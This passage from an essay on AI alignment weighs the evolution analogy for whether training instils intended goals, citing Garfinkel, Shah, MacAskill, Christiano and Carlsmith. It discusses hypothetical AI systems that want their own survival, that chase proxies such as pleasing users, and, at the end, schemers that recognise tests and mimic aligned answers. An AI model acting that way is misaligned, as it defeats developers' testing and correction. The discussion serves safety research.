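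On the second question, a small share of separating levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, and blacksnakes came to avoid toads within a few dozen generations at most. But "get the coin" and "leave toads alone" are both simple targets, so these results show that separating cases can correct a failure for simple targets, but not how well they work for complicated ones.

We can't answer the third question by studying animals, because we have no list of the targets selection might have hit, sorted by length. Researchers could test it in machines by training systems on goals of different lengths while holding the share of separating cases constant. Shah has suggested a similar experiment, in which researchers would choose a language model's "ancestral environment" and observe how the model behaves outside it. One advantage of using such a model is that we know far more about its training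 data than about how people lived in the Pleistocene.

A goal with many parts can fail more often even if generalization is the only problem. Suppose training separates each part from its nearest rival with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. A one-part goal comes out right 95 per cent of the time, a goal with 20 parts 36 per cent of the time, and a goal with 100 parts 0.6 per cent of the time. A study that only found more failures among goals with more parts would not show which diagnosis was correct. To do that, it would have to hold the coverage of the whole goal fixed.

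### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher, accepts that humans care about much besides their genes but doubts that this is bad news. He argues that if selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, we should expect training to produce AI systems that cared only about preserving their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such systems would have obvious reasons to act badly. If finding that humans cared only about their genes would have been more alarming, then finding that they care about other things can't be alarming as well.

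The logic is sound, since if one finding raises the probability of a disaster, the opposite finding has to lower it. But two disasters are possible. An AI system might want something its developers never intended, or it might want its own survival above everything else. If humans were devoted to their genes, the first would look less likely and the second more likely. Because humans aren't, the first looks more likely and the second less. Whether that is good or bad news overall depends on which danger seemed greater beforehand. It also depends on what in AI corresponds to genes. If the analogue of fitness is the score rather than the parameters, humans devoted to their genes would suggest AI systems devoted to their scores, which would be safe only if the score captured everything that mattered.

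Garfinkel adds cases where selection produced the desired result. People whose genes led them to set themselves on fire left fewer descendants, and people now strongly want to avoid burning. Violence is a harder case because it was sometimes advantageous. On high estimates, there was about one killing for every four human ancestors, yet most people today find it very difficult to kill. Garfinkel gives selection a B− here because strong incentives can overcome the aversion, a minority hardly feel it, and it weakens as the method becomes less like those of the past, so that killing with a drone is easier than killing with a rock. The generalization diagnosis predicts this last weakness.

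Shah replied that the human case is not much evidence either way for anyone who already accepts that training leaves several goals possible. Developers, unlike natural selection, are trying to solve the problem. He found the example of killing only slightly reassuring, because AI systems will not face the situations that human ancestors faced.

### Training AI on what people value

If the complexity diagnosis is right, the goals that are easy to instil leave out most of what people care about. The remedy would be more information about human values, through more examples, more detailed ratings and systems that have already learned the relevant concepts. Each addition should help somewhat, and the remaining failures should appear in ordinary use, where developers can find and correct them.

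If the generalization diagnosis is right, a system can behave well in every ordinary case and still have learned the wrong goal. Rating another million ordinary conversations would then do little to correct it. Developers would need cases where the intended goal and its proxy lead to different behavior. For example, to distinguish helpfulness from pleasing the user, they could ask the system for advice when the honest answer is unwelcome, and have someone who knows the facts judge the response. Complex values would still increase the number of cases needed, because each part of the target can have its own proxies.

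Here developers have an advantage that selection lacked. In a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Will MacAskill points out that developers can observe a system in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour in detail, examine its internal workings to some extent, and train against a desire for power, which selection often rewarded. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is. He expects that humans bred carefully for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though this might fail at abilities far beyond ours.

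Defenders of the book reply that it uses evolution as evidence only for its first step, that the relationship between training and the resulting goals is complicated. Its pessimism also depends on claims that developers will fail to notice some problems, that patches will not hold, and that other problems will appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built a successor. So proposed tests weaken the argument only if they can detect those later problems. One defender argues that tests can't detect the most important one, just as giving a person slightly more power each week wouldn't show how they would behave as emperor of the galaxy, and nobody could stage that situation convincingly.

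Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks developers can use whatever adversarial cases they like to discourage ambitious goals before a system understands that it is in training. They may still fail to think of every proxy, which is a milder form of the difficulty selection had. They may also not know when the system begins to understand its situation, and a model that has read much of the internet may be close to doing so before this training starts. The system could also acquire new goals afterwards, as it reflects on what it wants.

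Once a system can recognise a test, an unusual case may no longer separate the goals it was designed to distinguish. A schemer would give the same answer as a system that shared its developers' values, just as Carlsmith's third kind of person would raise as many children as the first. More such cases would not help. Developers would need cases that the system could not tell from real use, or a way to identify its goals without relying on its behaviour.
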